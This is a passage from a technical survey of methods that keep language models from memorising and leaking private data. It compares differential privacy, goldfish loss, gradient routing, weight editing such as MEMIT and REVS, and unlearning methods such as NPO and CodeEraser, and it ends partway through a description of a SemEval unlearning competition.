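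Dilution probably works in principle but is hard to apply. In the experiment, the corpus grew while the number of copies stayed fixed. A developer who adds more web pages will also add more copies of a key that people have pasted on many sites, so the key's share of the corpus may hardly change. A message that exists only once will make up a smaller share. But developers with more data tend to train larger models, which memorise more readily, and a company with a small collection of private documents may have nothing suitable to dilute it with.

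The advice on ordering is weaker because *Unmasking the Secret Code*, the OpenAI study from October 2026, found that the effect can reverse. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 20 billion weights on data in which each planted four-digit code appeared eight times. They varied when the codes appeared and whether the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, stayed constant or fell towards the end. The table shows the median exposure in bits, out of a maximum of 13.3.

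| Learning rate | Codes in the first fifth | Codes in the middle fifth | Codes in the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.7 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| Falling | 8.8 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

When the learning rate fell during training, examples placed late leaked least because they barely changed the weights. These were fine-tuning runs, whereas *Hubble* studied pre-training, so the two results do not contradict each other. A developer relying on ordering should test it with canaries under the intended training schedule.

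Ordering also requires knowing which text is sensitive, and a developer who knows that a particular message is sensitive can simply delete it. Ordering makes more sense for whole sources, because a developer could train on forums and mailing lists first and on encyclopaedias and textbooks later without examining individual posts. However, if the developer releases a copy of the model from early in training, it may still contain sensitive text that the final version has forgotten.

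### Leaving tokens out of the loss

The goldfish loss is a small change to the training objective. The program drops some tokens from the loss, so the model never practises predicting them, although it still reads them as context for later tokens. If G is the set of tokens that remain, the loss becomes

loss = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the i in G

If training skips a word in a passage, the model has to guess that word when reciting the passage, and a wrong guess may make the text that follows differ from the original. Training must drop the same tokens from every copy of the passage, or the model will learn from one copy what another leaves out. The program therefore decides whether to drop a token by computing a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the tokens just before it, because identical text always gives the same hash.

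The method does not require anyone to label secrets, and it works at large scale. *Apertus* (2025) describes using it to pre-train a family of open models, the largest of which has 70 billion weights. But the program used there selects which tokens to drop using a fingerprint of the previous 50 tokens. This fails on near-duplicates, because changing one word alters which of the following tokens the program drops.

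An API key pasted into different programs causes the same problem here as in deduplication, because the surrounding lines differ. Each copy is missing different characters, so the model learns the whole key from the copies together.

Even identical copies may get little protection. If the program drops one token in 50, a 32-character hexadecimal key with one token per character has about a 52% chance of losing none. If it loses one, an attacker who extracts the other 31 characters needs at most 16 guesses to find the missing one. Dropping a quarter of all tokens would nearly always leave several gaps in the key, but it would also remove a quarter of the training signal.

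There is even less reason to expect the goldfish loss to protect a contextual secret. The program might drop "divorced" from Alice's message, but it will probably keep the word in Bob's message to Charlie, where different words come before it. The goldfish loss is meant to prevent recitation, and a model can reveal the divorce without reciting anything.

### Steering memorised text into removable parts

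Another group of methods lets the model memorise but tries to confine the memorised material to a part of the network that the developer can later remove.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) gives each training sequence its own small group of neurons, the units that make up a network. These neurons are active only for that sequence, alongside shared neurons that every sequence uses. Training on other sequences rarely changes the assigned neurons, so memorised content builds up in them instead of fading between repetitions. After training, the developer switches off the assigned neurons and keeps the shared ones.

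This method doesn't need labels for secrets, but it does need a way to recognise when the same sequence recurs. Paraphrases are therefore likely to defeat it. Three differently worded messages about Alice's divorce would go to three groups of neurons, while the shared neurons would be trained on all three. Since the shared neurons are meant to learn what many sequences have in common, they would be likely to learn about the divorce.

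Gradient routing instead requires someone to label the examples to isolate. Those examples can then change only a designated part of the network, so deleting that part should delete what the model learned from them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this on biology knowledge, comparing its own variant with the original gradient routing and with a method much like memorisation sinks. The two older methods were about as good as a weak data filter at removing the target while keeping other knowledge, but needed more computation to reach the same result.

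*LACUNA* (2026) extended this work by confining invented personal data to 5% of the weights in models with one billion and seven billion weights. When it allowed only 1% or 2%, the models did not memorise the data reliably. So developers can confine known personal details to part of a model, but that part can't be very small. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied the idea to training by trial and error. Whenever a detector flagged unwanted behaviour, training updated only a removable add-on to the model.

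In both cases, a person or an automated system has to identify the material during training. Routing is most attractive when a developer wants one model with the sensitive material for authorised staff and another without it for everyone else. If no one should ever have the material, and somebody has already labelled it, leaving it out of training is simpler.

### Fine-tuning on private documents

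An organisation can apply differential privacy to fine-tuning alone. This takes far less compute than private pre-training but, as the *VaultGemma* report points out, it protects only the fine-tuning documents, so anything the model memorised earlier remains.

Developers often assume that a secret is safe if it appears only in the model's input and not in the output the model is trained to produce. For example, a hospital might train a model to turn a patient's letter into a follow-up plan. The patient's name is in the letter but not in the plan, and the loss is computed only on the plan.

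Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this with 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries and a Llama model with one billion weights. They gave the fine-tuned model the 50 tokens before a patient's name and the name's first letter, and counted how often it completed the name correctly. They compared defences over several training runs. The task score measures how closely the model's plans match the real ones.

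| Defence | Names extracted, average | Different names, average | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 14.0 | 0.719 |
| Differential privacy | 27.3 | 13.0 | 0.701 |
| Unlearning after fine-tuning | 29.0 | 13.8 | 0.700 |
| Preference training | 31.0 | 13.0 | 0.721 |

Preference training shows the model pairs of texts, one with names and one with the names masked, and teaches it to favour the masked one. A fourth defence penalised the model during fine-tuning for predicting labelled names. In the one run reported for these summaries, the model produced 6,841 correct names with this defence, compared with 91 without any defence.

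Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best defences reduced direct memorisation by only about 40%. The number of different names hardly changed. But the original Llama model already completed 25 names correctly before any fine-tuning, 15 of them different. It had presumably never seen these letters, so many of the completions are probably good guesses at common German names. Differential privacy removed most of what fine-tuning had added to that baseline.

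The ranking also changed with the size of the model. With eight billion weights, preference training cut the count from 48 names to 3, while the count with differential privacy was 50. These figures come from single runs, and the smaller model's results varied a lot between runs. Repetition was a poor guide to risk, since how often a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it.

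Why would a model memorise text that it never has to predict? *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), which also found verbatim memorisation of text whose gradients the developers had masked, offers a tentative explanation. An update that makes an answer A more probable after a question Q also makes Q itself more probable if

∇ log P(A | Q) · ∇ log P(Q) > 0

that is, if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. This can easily happen when question and answer share a subject and a style.

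### When the answer contains the secret

The risk changes when the secret is in the answer the model learns to write. *Unmasking the Secret Code* tested this with a model that sorts bank customers' queries. Each planted example had a four-digit reference code in the answer. In some training runs the customer's message also contained the code, and in others the researchers replaced the code in the message with a "redacted" marker. They always hid the code when testing.

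When the message had contained the code, the median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances, because the model could copy the code without memorising it. If the researchers put a different code in the message, the model copied that one. When the message had not contained the code, the model could produce the right code only by memorising it, and exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 appearances.

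Partial cleaning can therefore be worse than none. If a tool masks an account number in the customer's message but misses it in the reply, fine-tuning trains the model to recall the number from memory instead of copying it from the message. Before fine-tuning, a developer should at least search the answers for names, numbers and codes that don't appear in the corresponding inputs.

Contextual secrets may be especially exposed to this problem, because people who know each other often write things that can't be predicted from the preceding messages. Suppose Charlie asks "How's Alice?" and a model learns to write Bob's reply, "She's getting divorced." The model can't work out that answer from the question, so it has to memorise it. The study used codes, so applying its results to contextual secrets is an inference.

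It also gives a reason to doubt that any fixed number of repetitions is safe. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when all the planted codes appeared four times, but the maximum of 13.3 bits when the same data also contained codes repeated more often. A secret that seems hard to extract in a small trial may be easy to extract once the model trains on the complete collection.

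### Which controls need the secret in advance

| Control | Must someone identify the secret first? | For a repeated API key | For Alice's divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy for each passage | No | Strong guarantee for a few copies | Weak guarantee once several passages mention it |
| Differential privacy for each person's messages | No, but someone must record who took part in each message | Strong if few people shared the key | Good while one person took part in every mention |
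| Differential privacy for each listed secret | Yes, with every example that contains it | Practical | Only for the mentions that someone has found |
| Diluting in a larger corpus | No | Little help if the copies grow with the corpus | Probably some help |
| Placing early in training | Yes, or at least its source | Depends on the learning rate | Depends on the learning rate; untested for paraphrases |
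| Goldfish loss | No | Unreliable when the surrounding lines differ | Little reason to expect protection |
| Memorisation sinks | No, but the program must recognise repeated text | Plausible for exact copies of a file | Paraphrases probably defeat it |
| Gradient routing | Yes | Possible, but deletion is simpler | Only for labelled messages |
| Preference training or penalties on labelled text | Yes | Untested; mixed results for names | Untested |

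## Editing the weights that produce a secret

Anyone who holds a model's weights can try to change the ones that produce a memorised secret. Model editing calculates that change directly, without further training. Researchers first developed it to correct outdated facts and later adapted it to remove private data.

### Feed-forward layers as a memory

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. The final hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and contain about two thirds of the weights.

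Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that a feed-forward layer works like a memory. Its output is

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

where x is the hidden state, K and V are matrices of weights, and f is a simple function that, in the model they studied, turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of K is a key, which responds to some pattern in the text so far. The matching row of V is a value, which the layer adds to the hidden state in proportion to the key's response.

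The team sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text openings that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one pattern in every key's openings. One key responded to text ending in a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and another to text about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to particular words, while those in the upper layers responded more often to topics.

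A secret is rarely stored in a single key-value pair that an editor could delete. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 pairs in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top-ranked token in the layer's output was not the top-ranked token for any single value.

### The MEMIT formula

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, an editing method based on this account. It changes only the second matrix, W, of a feed-forward layer. In MEMIT, the "key" k is the whole list of responses that a prompt produces, so the layer writes the value Wk.

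Suppose that training has chosen W to match the old keys K₀ to their values V₀ with the smallest possible squared error. Then W satisfies

WC = V₀K₀ᵀ, where C = K₀K₀ᵀ

The editor wants to add new keys K* with new values V*, and to disturb the old pairs as little as possible. The best new matrix W + Δ satisfies

(W + Δ)(C + K*K*ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V*K*ᵀ

Subtracting the old condition from the new one and solving for the change gives

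Δ = (V* − WK*) K*ᵀ (C + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹

The first bracket is the difference between the layer's target output and its current output. The matrix C describes how strongly other text activates each part of a key. No list of the old keys exists, so MEMIT estimates C from a sample of text.

An invented layer, in which each key is two numbers and each value is a single number, shows how the formula works. The first number in a key is 1 if the text is a request for an email address, and the second is 1 if the text is about a woman called Priya. A positive value makes the model more likely to produce Priya's real address, and a negative value makes it more likely to produce a dummy address.

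Before the edit, W = (0, 5). The prompt "Priya's email address is" has the key (1, 1), so the layer writes 5 and the model leaks the address. The editor wants −5, which makes the gap −10. Other text asks for email addresses far more often than it mentions Priya, so let C have 1 and 1/8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rest of the formula then comes to (0.1, 0.8), and

Δ = −10 × (0.1, 0.8) = (−1, −8)

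The new matrix is W + Δ = (−1, −3).

| Prompt | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's email address | (1, 1) | 5 | −4 |
| Someone else's email address | (1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Priya's job | (0, 1) | 5 | −3 |
| The weather | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The edited prompt reaches −4 instead of −5 because the formula balances the new association against older ones. Most of the change falls on the part of the key that identifies Priya, since other text seldom uses it. As an unwanted side effect, requests for other people's addresses shift slightly towards the dummy. The weather prompt shares nothing with the edited key, so the edit doesn't affect it.

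In a real model, the editor also has to find the new value. MEMIT searches for a hidden state that maximises the probability of the desired answer, then spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights).

Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 false statements like "Michael Jordan plays baseball" into GPT-J at once. The new answer became more probable than the true one for 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of rephrasings. For similar subjects that the edits should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits.

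### Private Memorization Editing

Ruzzetti and colleagues use the same formula to replace memorised personal data. Their method, Private Memorization Editing, has five steps:

1. Prompt the model with passages from its training data, and keep every prompt p after which it produces the private item t.
2. Choose a harmless dummy of the same type.
3. Search for a final hidden state that makes the dummy as probable as possible after p.
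4. Estimate how much each layer contributed to the original leak.
5. Give each layer a matching share of the new hidden state as its new value, and update every layer with the formula.

The fourth step relies on the fact that the final hidden state is a sum of what the layers add. For each layer l, the method takes the running total x_l of the feed-forward outputs up to that point and measures how far it extends in the direction of the final state x_L:

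contribution = (x_l · x_L) / ‖x_L‖²

It then divides each contribution by the total, so the shares add up to 1. This takes one extra pass through the model per prompt.

The researchers tested the method on real email addresses from the Enron corpus and on phone numbers and web addresses from Common Crawl. They made each edit with the 200 tokens that preceded the item in the training data, then tried shorter prompts and prompts containing little more than the person's name. The table shows how many email addresses GPT-J leaked. GRACE, an older method, corrects the model's internal state when a familiar prompt appears, without changing the weights.

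| Prompt | Before editing | After Private Memorization Editing | After GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens of training text | 537 | 0 | 7 |
| 100 tokens | 476 | 1 | 386 |
| 50 tokens | 353 | 1 | 313 |
| Name in an imitation email header | 68 | 0 | 68 |

GRACE was nearly perfect on the prompts used for the edit but almost useless on shorter versions of the same text. Private Memorization Editing worked on all of them, so it did more than block 537 specific prompts.

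It was less thorough on web addresses. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a smaller model, leaked 75 of them before editing and 16 afterwards, compared with 11 after editing with MEMIT. On GPT-J, the count fell from 168 to 2.

The team also edited all three types of data in GPT-J together. Summed across the three lengths of training prompt, leaks fell from 2,179 to 5, compared with 20 after MEMIT. (The paper gives 2,655 as the total before editing, but this seems to count one group of 476 email leaks twice.) The edited model did about as well as before on standard benchmarks.

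These counts cover only exact leaks when the model always picks its most probable next token. The test would count an address as removed even if it had only dropped to the second most probable output, where it could still leak under random sampling. Ruzzetti and colleagues leave repeated queries with random sampling to future work.

### Lowering the rank of a secret's rarest tokens

*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) applies a stricter test. Its method receives the full score for a secret only if at least one of two chosen tokens falls outside the model's 100 most probable next tokens. The method also needs no dummy, because it only makes the secret less probable.

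REVS first picks the two rarest tokens in the secret, since an attacker needs every token to reconstruct it. In "lewis.david@email.com", these are "wis" and "avid". The method leaves "@email" and ".com" alone because many other addresses contain them.

For each of the two tokens, REVS looks for layers whose output ranks the token highly. Within those layers it looks for neurons that the prompt activates strongly and that also promote the token. A neuron here is one column n of the layer's second matrix. Multiplying it by the model's output matrix U gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

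v = Un

REVS lowers the target token's score in v and converts the result back into weights with U†, an approximate inverse of U. Because the conversion is inexact, REVS repeats the process until the token reaches a target rank, which for Llama-3-8B was about 105,000 among 128,256 tokens. It then edits more neurons until the layer's overall output no longer ranks the token highly, up to a limit of 45 neurons per layer for email addresses and 130 for identity numbers.

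The researchers tried this on invented US Social Security numbers, which they taught the models by fine-tuning, and on email and web addresses that the models had memorised in pre-training. All scores are out of 100.

| Model and target | Secret suppressed | Other memorised items still reproduced | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, planted identity numbers | 98.9 | 82.2 | 89.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, email addresses | 59.7 | 65.7 | 62.4 |
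| Llama-3-8B, web addresses | 78.2 | 30.9 | 44.3 |
| GPT-J, planted identity numbers | 99.9 | 70.3 | 81.5 |
| GPT-J, email addresses | 97.2 | 69.0 | 80.7 |

The combined score is a harmonic mean, which is low if any component is low. For identity numbers, it has a third component, which measures the method's success on sentences that contain the same number but were not used in the edit. The method scored 89.7 on this component with Llama-3-8B, so leaving it out would hardly change the combined score. The best competing method reached combined scores of only 37, 50 and 28 on the three Llama-3-8B tasks.

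The score on Llama-3-8B may have fallen so much from identity numbers to web addresses because planted secrets are easier to remove. The model was fine-tuned gently on the planted numbers, for only four passes, while many of the email addresses came from copyright notices in source code, which people copy widely. But on GPT-J the score barely fell, from 81.5 to 80.7, so the difference between planted and natural memorisation can't explain the drop unless something specific to Llama-3-8B also contributed.

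The tests also differed in size, with each run removing either 20 distinct identity numbers or 50 email or web addresses. The score for naturally memorised items tended to fall as the number of items grew. The researchers tuned REVS separately for identity numbers and emails, then reused the email settings for web addresses.

The web addresses were easier to suppress than the emails, scoring 78.2 against 59.7, but their combined score was low because the model could no longer reproduce most of the web addresses it was supposed to keep. Each had at least 40 characters, so a change to any one of many tokens would make it count as lost. Many probably also shared fragments with the targets. These results are weak evidence about prose, since every target was an exact string.

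### Testing the claim about contextual secrets

Ruzzetti and colleagues write that when a secret is contextual, their method, like any other editing method and even data sanitisation, "cannot modify model generation at this level". They did not test contextual secrets, and only part of the claim follows from how the methods work.

Private Memorization Editing relies on a search for exact leaks, so it has nothing to edit if a model reveals Alice's divorce only in wording that differs from the training text.

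The formula also limits how far a single edit reaches. If the edited prompt has the key k* and another prompt has the key k′, the layer's output for the other prompt changes by

Δk′ = (v* − Wk*) × [k*ᵀ(C + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹k′]

The term in square brackets is a single number, which is close to zero when the keys have little in common, as with the prompt about the weather. An edit to "Alice is getting" may therefore have no effect on the answer to "Who should be invited with Alice to the company dinner?" But the algebra doesn't show how similar the keys for these two prompts are. Upper layers respond to topics, so different questions about Alice's marriage could have quite similar keys.

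MEMIT's results suggest that some forms of editing can help. Its edits carried over to 88.6% of rephrasings, and Alice's divorce can fit the format it requires, with Alice as the subject, marital status as the relation and "divorced" as the object. Entering that fact would probably change the answer to most direct questions about her marriage.

Less direct questions are harder:

- MEMIT takes its key from the last token of the subject's name, and the rephrasings in its test all kept the name. A conversation that refers to Alice as "she" doesn't supply it.
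- Edits work in one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits, so "Which of my colleagues is getting divorced?" would also need its own.
- An implied statement, such as Bob's question about custody, requires a further edit with a different object.

Even a high success rate leaves gaps. If each of the 40 test questions suggested earlier independently had an 88.6% chance of being safe, the chance of all 40 being safe would be under 1%. Failures probably cluster around particular facts, which would raise that chance, but a persistent user would still have a good chance of finding a gap. The 88.6% figure is also generous, because it only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one.

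MEMIT can make thousands of edits at once, but somebody still has to think of every question that could reveal the secret and find a safe answer to each. Even one safe answer about Alice's marriage is hard to write.

REVS has a different problem with prose, because "Alice is getting divorced" contains no rare tokens. Lowering the rank of "divorced" could interfere with statements about other people, and the model could still generate text saying that her marriage is over. Ashuach and colleagues say that they target particular token sequences, not broader knowledge.

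The remark about data sanitisation is too strong. If someone finds and deletes every message about the divorce before training, the model can't learn it from them. Nobody has proved that editing cannot remove such information, but there is no evidence that any existing method can do so reliably.

### Does it help to know where a fact is?

MEMIT edits the layers that causal tracing suggests matter most for recalling facts. Causal tracing adds noise to a model's representation of part of a prompt, then restores the model's original internal state one place at a time. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92 as the location of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The tester then restores the original state at a few layers and measures how much of the probability returns.

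Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing where a model stores a fact predicts which layer to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each at several layers with ROME, the single-layer method that preceded MEMIT. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average success was 99% at its usual layer and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

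Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the editing task, including erasing a fact. Tracing results were related to editing success in only one variant, which didn't involve erasing, and even there the choice of layer mattered far more.

If an edit succeeds almost anywhere in the model, it may be overriding a fact instead of deleting it at its source. Overriding would be enough to correct an outdated answer, but it might leave a secret recoverable. Ruzzetti and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to update every layer.

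Later work has looked for better places to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) selects layers by analysing gradients. *PATCH* (2025) traces the circuits, or groups of connected components, through which a fine-tuned model leaks names, locations or race, and edits those circuits. It targets types of information instead of single strings, and one of those types, race, has no fixed format. But someone must still define each category in advance, so a divorce or a plant closure would each need a new one.

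### Editing longer text and whole concepts

Facts with a subject, a relation and an object cover only a small part of what people write. *ManiEdit* (2026) notes that a single key and value are often not enough for a long passage. *AnyEdit++* (2026) divides the passage into chunks based on how surprising each token is, then edits them one after another. This could help with the missing dummy answer, because an editor could replace a leak with a full, careful reply. The editor would still have to know which prompts lead to the leak.

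Editing with prose also creates a dependence on context. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on passages that each contained several facts, then asked about the facts one by one. Scores were up to 56% lower for facts near the end of a passage. When the researchers put the preceding text before the question, without including the answer, the correct answer regained most of its lost probability, which showed that the models had learned the facts but needed that text to recall them.

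Training on paraphrases made recall worse, and splitting the passages into sentences left pronouns with nothing to refer to. The team's own method, which trains the model to make similar predictions with long and short contexts, reduced the dependence by 45%. These results concern adding knowledge. If removing it works similarly, an edit based on Alice's conversation with Bob might work when a prompt repeats that conversation but fail when a stranger asks about her.

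Concept erasure comes closer to handling contextual secrets because it starts from a collection of sentences rather than a target string. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) breaks feed-forward weights down into interpretable features and removes those linked to a concept. The model's accuracy on questions about the concept fell to 7.7% at best.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, found that such edits leave out the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. They tested 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and the Second World War. After they edited only the feed-forward layers of an eight-billion-weight Llama model, it still answered 43.8% of multiple-choice questions about the concept correctly. Editing the embeddings as well reduced this to 29.1%, compared with 25% for guessing.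 On open questions, the share fell from 10.7% to 6.7%.

The edits also damaged related knowledge. The edited model correctly answered 56% of open questions about topics similar to the removed one, such as other fantasy novels when Harry Potter was removed. With a control that only added noise to the same embeddings, the figure was 76%.

Suslik and colleagues used 300 Wikipedia sentences for each concept, while Alice's divorce appears in only three messages. Harry Potter also has distinctive words, such as "Hogwarts", which an editor can change with little effect on other topics, whereas Alice's messages consist of words like "custody" that the model must still handle correctly in text about other people. A project with its own code name and hundreds of internal documents would be a more promising target, but nobody seems to have tried concept erasure on private information of that kind.

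### When to edit

Editing is the right choice for someone who holds the weights, has a short list of exact strings to remove, and can't afford to retrain. It also helps to have the training text, because Private Memorization Editing takes its prompts from it. A customer who can only send questions to a model can't edit it.

The leaked API key fits these conditions. None of these experiments tested API keys, but the planted identity numbers are a reasonable comparison. An edit based on one sentence largely suppressed the number in four other sentences, which is encouraging for a key that people have pasted into different files.

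Editing all the strings at once is probably better than making a new edit for each request. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied up to 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J one at a time, and the damage to neighbouring facts grew steadily. Ruzzetti and colleagues haven't tested their method over repeated rounds.

Editing the weights is at most a stopgap for keeping Alice's divorce secret. If the model has revealed the divorce in reply to a known question, its owner can change that answer quickly, but should assume that other questions will still reveal it.

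## Unlearning by further training

Unlearning changes the model's weights through more training, much as the original training did, except that it rewards the model for predicting certain text badly. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves like one trained only on the retain set.

### Reversing the training loss

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two terms:

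loss = forget term + λ × retain term

The forget term shrinks as the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. The retain term grows if the model's behaviour on the retain set changes, and λ sets the weight of this term.

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, uses the forget term alone. If x is a prompt and y is the text to forget, it minimises

L_GA = average of log P(y | x) over the forget set

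This is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so each update makes the secret less probable.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because its loss, log P, falls without limit as P approaches zero. The updates also get stronger as the model forgets the token. In a simple classifier, the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − P, so in ordinary training it fades as P approaches 1. In gradient ascent, it grows from 0.01 when P is 0.99 to 0.99 when P is 0.01. Even after the model has forgotten the token, training keeps changing weights that the model needs for everything else. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model quickly loses all general ability and produces gibberish.

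One common restraint is a penalty for diverging from the original model. For a passage in the retain set, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ P_old(t) × log [P_old(t) / P_new(t)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token t. It is zero when the old and new models make identical predictions. Minimising L_GA + λ × KL therefore holds the model's behaviour steady on text like the retain set, but the forget term still has no lower limit.

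Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, changes the forget term itself:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log [1 + (P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x))^β]

This can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight

w = 2·P_new^β / (P_new^β + P_old^β)

At the start, the two models are identical and w is 1. If β is 1 and the secret's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, w is only 0.02, so training almost stops lowering that probability. With β at 0.1, w would still be 0.77, and as β approaches zero the method becomes plain gradient ascent. For a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

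They also tested both methods on TOFU, a dataset of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. When they removed two authors, gradient ascent came closest to the ideal at the sixth update and then quickly got worse. When they removed 20, only NPO with a retain term kept most of the model's general ability and also passed a statistical test, meaning that the test found no clear difference between its answers and those of a model that had never seen those authors.

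After NPO with a retain term, the model answered questions about the removed authors with fluent but false statements. This is harmless for an invented author, but a model that had unlearned Alice's divorce might make up something else about her marriage. Another forget term trains the model to reply "I don't know", but models trained that way also began to give this reply to common-sense questions.

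### CodeEraser and secrets in code

If a forget set contains whole code files, gradient ascent damages the harmless code along with the secrets. Chu and colleagues designed a method called CodeEraser to avoid this. In a line that sets a password, it makes the password less probable and continues ordinary training on the rest of the line, with a placeholder where the password was:

loss = L_GA(secret) + γ × L(surrounding code) + λ × L_KL

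Here L is the ordinary training loss. The last term keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's on unrelated code and pushes them further away on the secret.

The team scanned about 5.3 million Python files with a pattern-based tool, which found sensitive items in 18% of them. They then collected a pool of 10,000 strongly memorised samples for each of five models, or 50,000 in all. A standard run removed only 32 of these samples from one model, and the largest run removed 512.

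Two scores measure how much of a secret remains. Memorisation accuracy gives the model the true text up to each token and checks whether its top prediction is the true next token. For a text of N tokens,

memorisation accuracy = correct predictions / (N − 1)

Extraction likelihood is computed by having the model continue the text from each point in it. For each continuation, the metric takes the share of n-token sequences that also occur in the true continuation, then averages these shares.

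The paper's example is a 12-token comment about the program EasyBuild. The model predicted 6 of 11 tokens correctly, for an accuracy of 0.55. Starting from the word "This", it wrote "program is part of pyNLO, which is created by the". Two of the nine three-token sequences in this continuation match the real comment. The average over all starting points, which is the extraction likelihood, was 0.11. Extraction likelihood is stricter than accuracy because the model continues from its own output, so the true text doesn't correct its early errors.

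A secret counts as forgotten when its scores fall to the average for text that the model never saw in training. For the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, that text came from two sets of programming exercises that its developers had kept out of the training data.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Memorisation accuracy on secrets | Average cut in all memorisation scores | Coding performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
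| Before unlearning | 96.3% | – | – |
| Threshold for "forgotten" | 41.0% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 24.2% | 83.55% | 71.44% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 16.6% | 89.16% | 85.83% |
| CodeEraser | 8.5% | 93.89% | 99.99% |

The paper's introduction says that CodeEraser kept 99.00% of performance, but the detailed scores average 99.99%. CodeEraser took 46.88 seconds per sample, or about 25 minutes for a batch of 32.

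The threshold for forgetting is too lenient for random keys. Ordinary code is repetitive, so the model predicts 41% of its tokens correctly even when it has never seen the file. It should get only about 6% of an unseen random hexadecimal key right if each character is one token. Yet a model that still predicted 13 of a key's 32 characters correctly would pass. CodeEraser went far below the threshold on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. But on the smaller CodeGen-350M, memorisation accuracy was still 45% after unlearning, against a threshold of 49%. Some of those correct predictions were probably easy, such as the "gmail.com" in an email address, but this result is weak evidence that the model forgot the sensitive data.

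Chu and colleagues also apply the threshold to the average of a batch, which can hide a secret that is still memorised. If 31 secrets score 6% and one scores 100%, the average is only 9%. The owner of a leaked key should therefore test that key separately.

CodeEraser removed less than the two simpler methods on both CodeGen models, but preserved more of their coding ability. On another model, CodeParrot, coding performance fell noticeably when a run removed 256 or more samples. Performance improved when the team removed only API keys and similar access keys from CodeParrot. The team suggests that such strings are outliers that interfere with the model. This is encouraging for the developer with an API key in a configuration file, because the key is easy to separate from the code around it.

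### SANI and confidential documents

A hospital may want to share a model that it has fine-tuned on its own records. Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs*, designed a method called SANI for such cases. It needs the original documents and a list of terms to remove, and it has two steps:

1. Reset a random half of the neurons in the model's last layer. This disrupts fine details and leaves the lower layers intact.
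2. Train the model again on the same documents, but never ask it to predict a listed term.

SANI doesn't use gradient ascent, so it avoids the runaway updates described above. Boutet and Magnana first tested it on BERT and GPT-2 models with just over 100 million weights, fine-tuned for 64 passes on 928 hospital discharge summaries that contained realistic substitute identifiers. After 13 more passes with SANI, BERT predicted hardly any identifiers, and its accuracy at predicting hidden words was as good as before.

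The second test used an ordinary BERT model and labelled 380 words from its training books as confidential, mostly names of people, places and organisations. The model reproduced about 25% of the occurrences of these words before unlearning and about 5% after one pass. Its score on an unrelated task, recognising the emotion in a text, hardly changed.

However, the model produced the rarest terms slightly more often than before. Boutet and Magnana think this is because the model had fewer words left to choose from. That is a serious weakness for removing private information, since a patient's name may appear only once or twice in the records.

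SANI also depends on a list of terms, which doesn't suit a contextual secret like the plan to close the northern plant. Listing "plant" and "loan" would keep the model from training on these words in every other document, and a paraphrase of the secret would still remain.

### Stories and biographies in the SemEval competition

Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, report on a competition that tested unlearning on identifiers and on prose. The organisers fine-tuned two OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, to memorise 1,387 short documents of three kinds:

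- invented stories of 150 to 200 words
- biographies of invented people, with birthdays, Social Security numbers, phone numbers, and email and home addresses
- real biographies from Wikipedia

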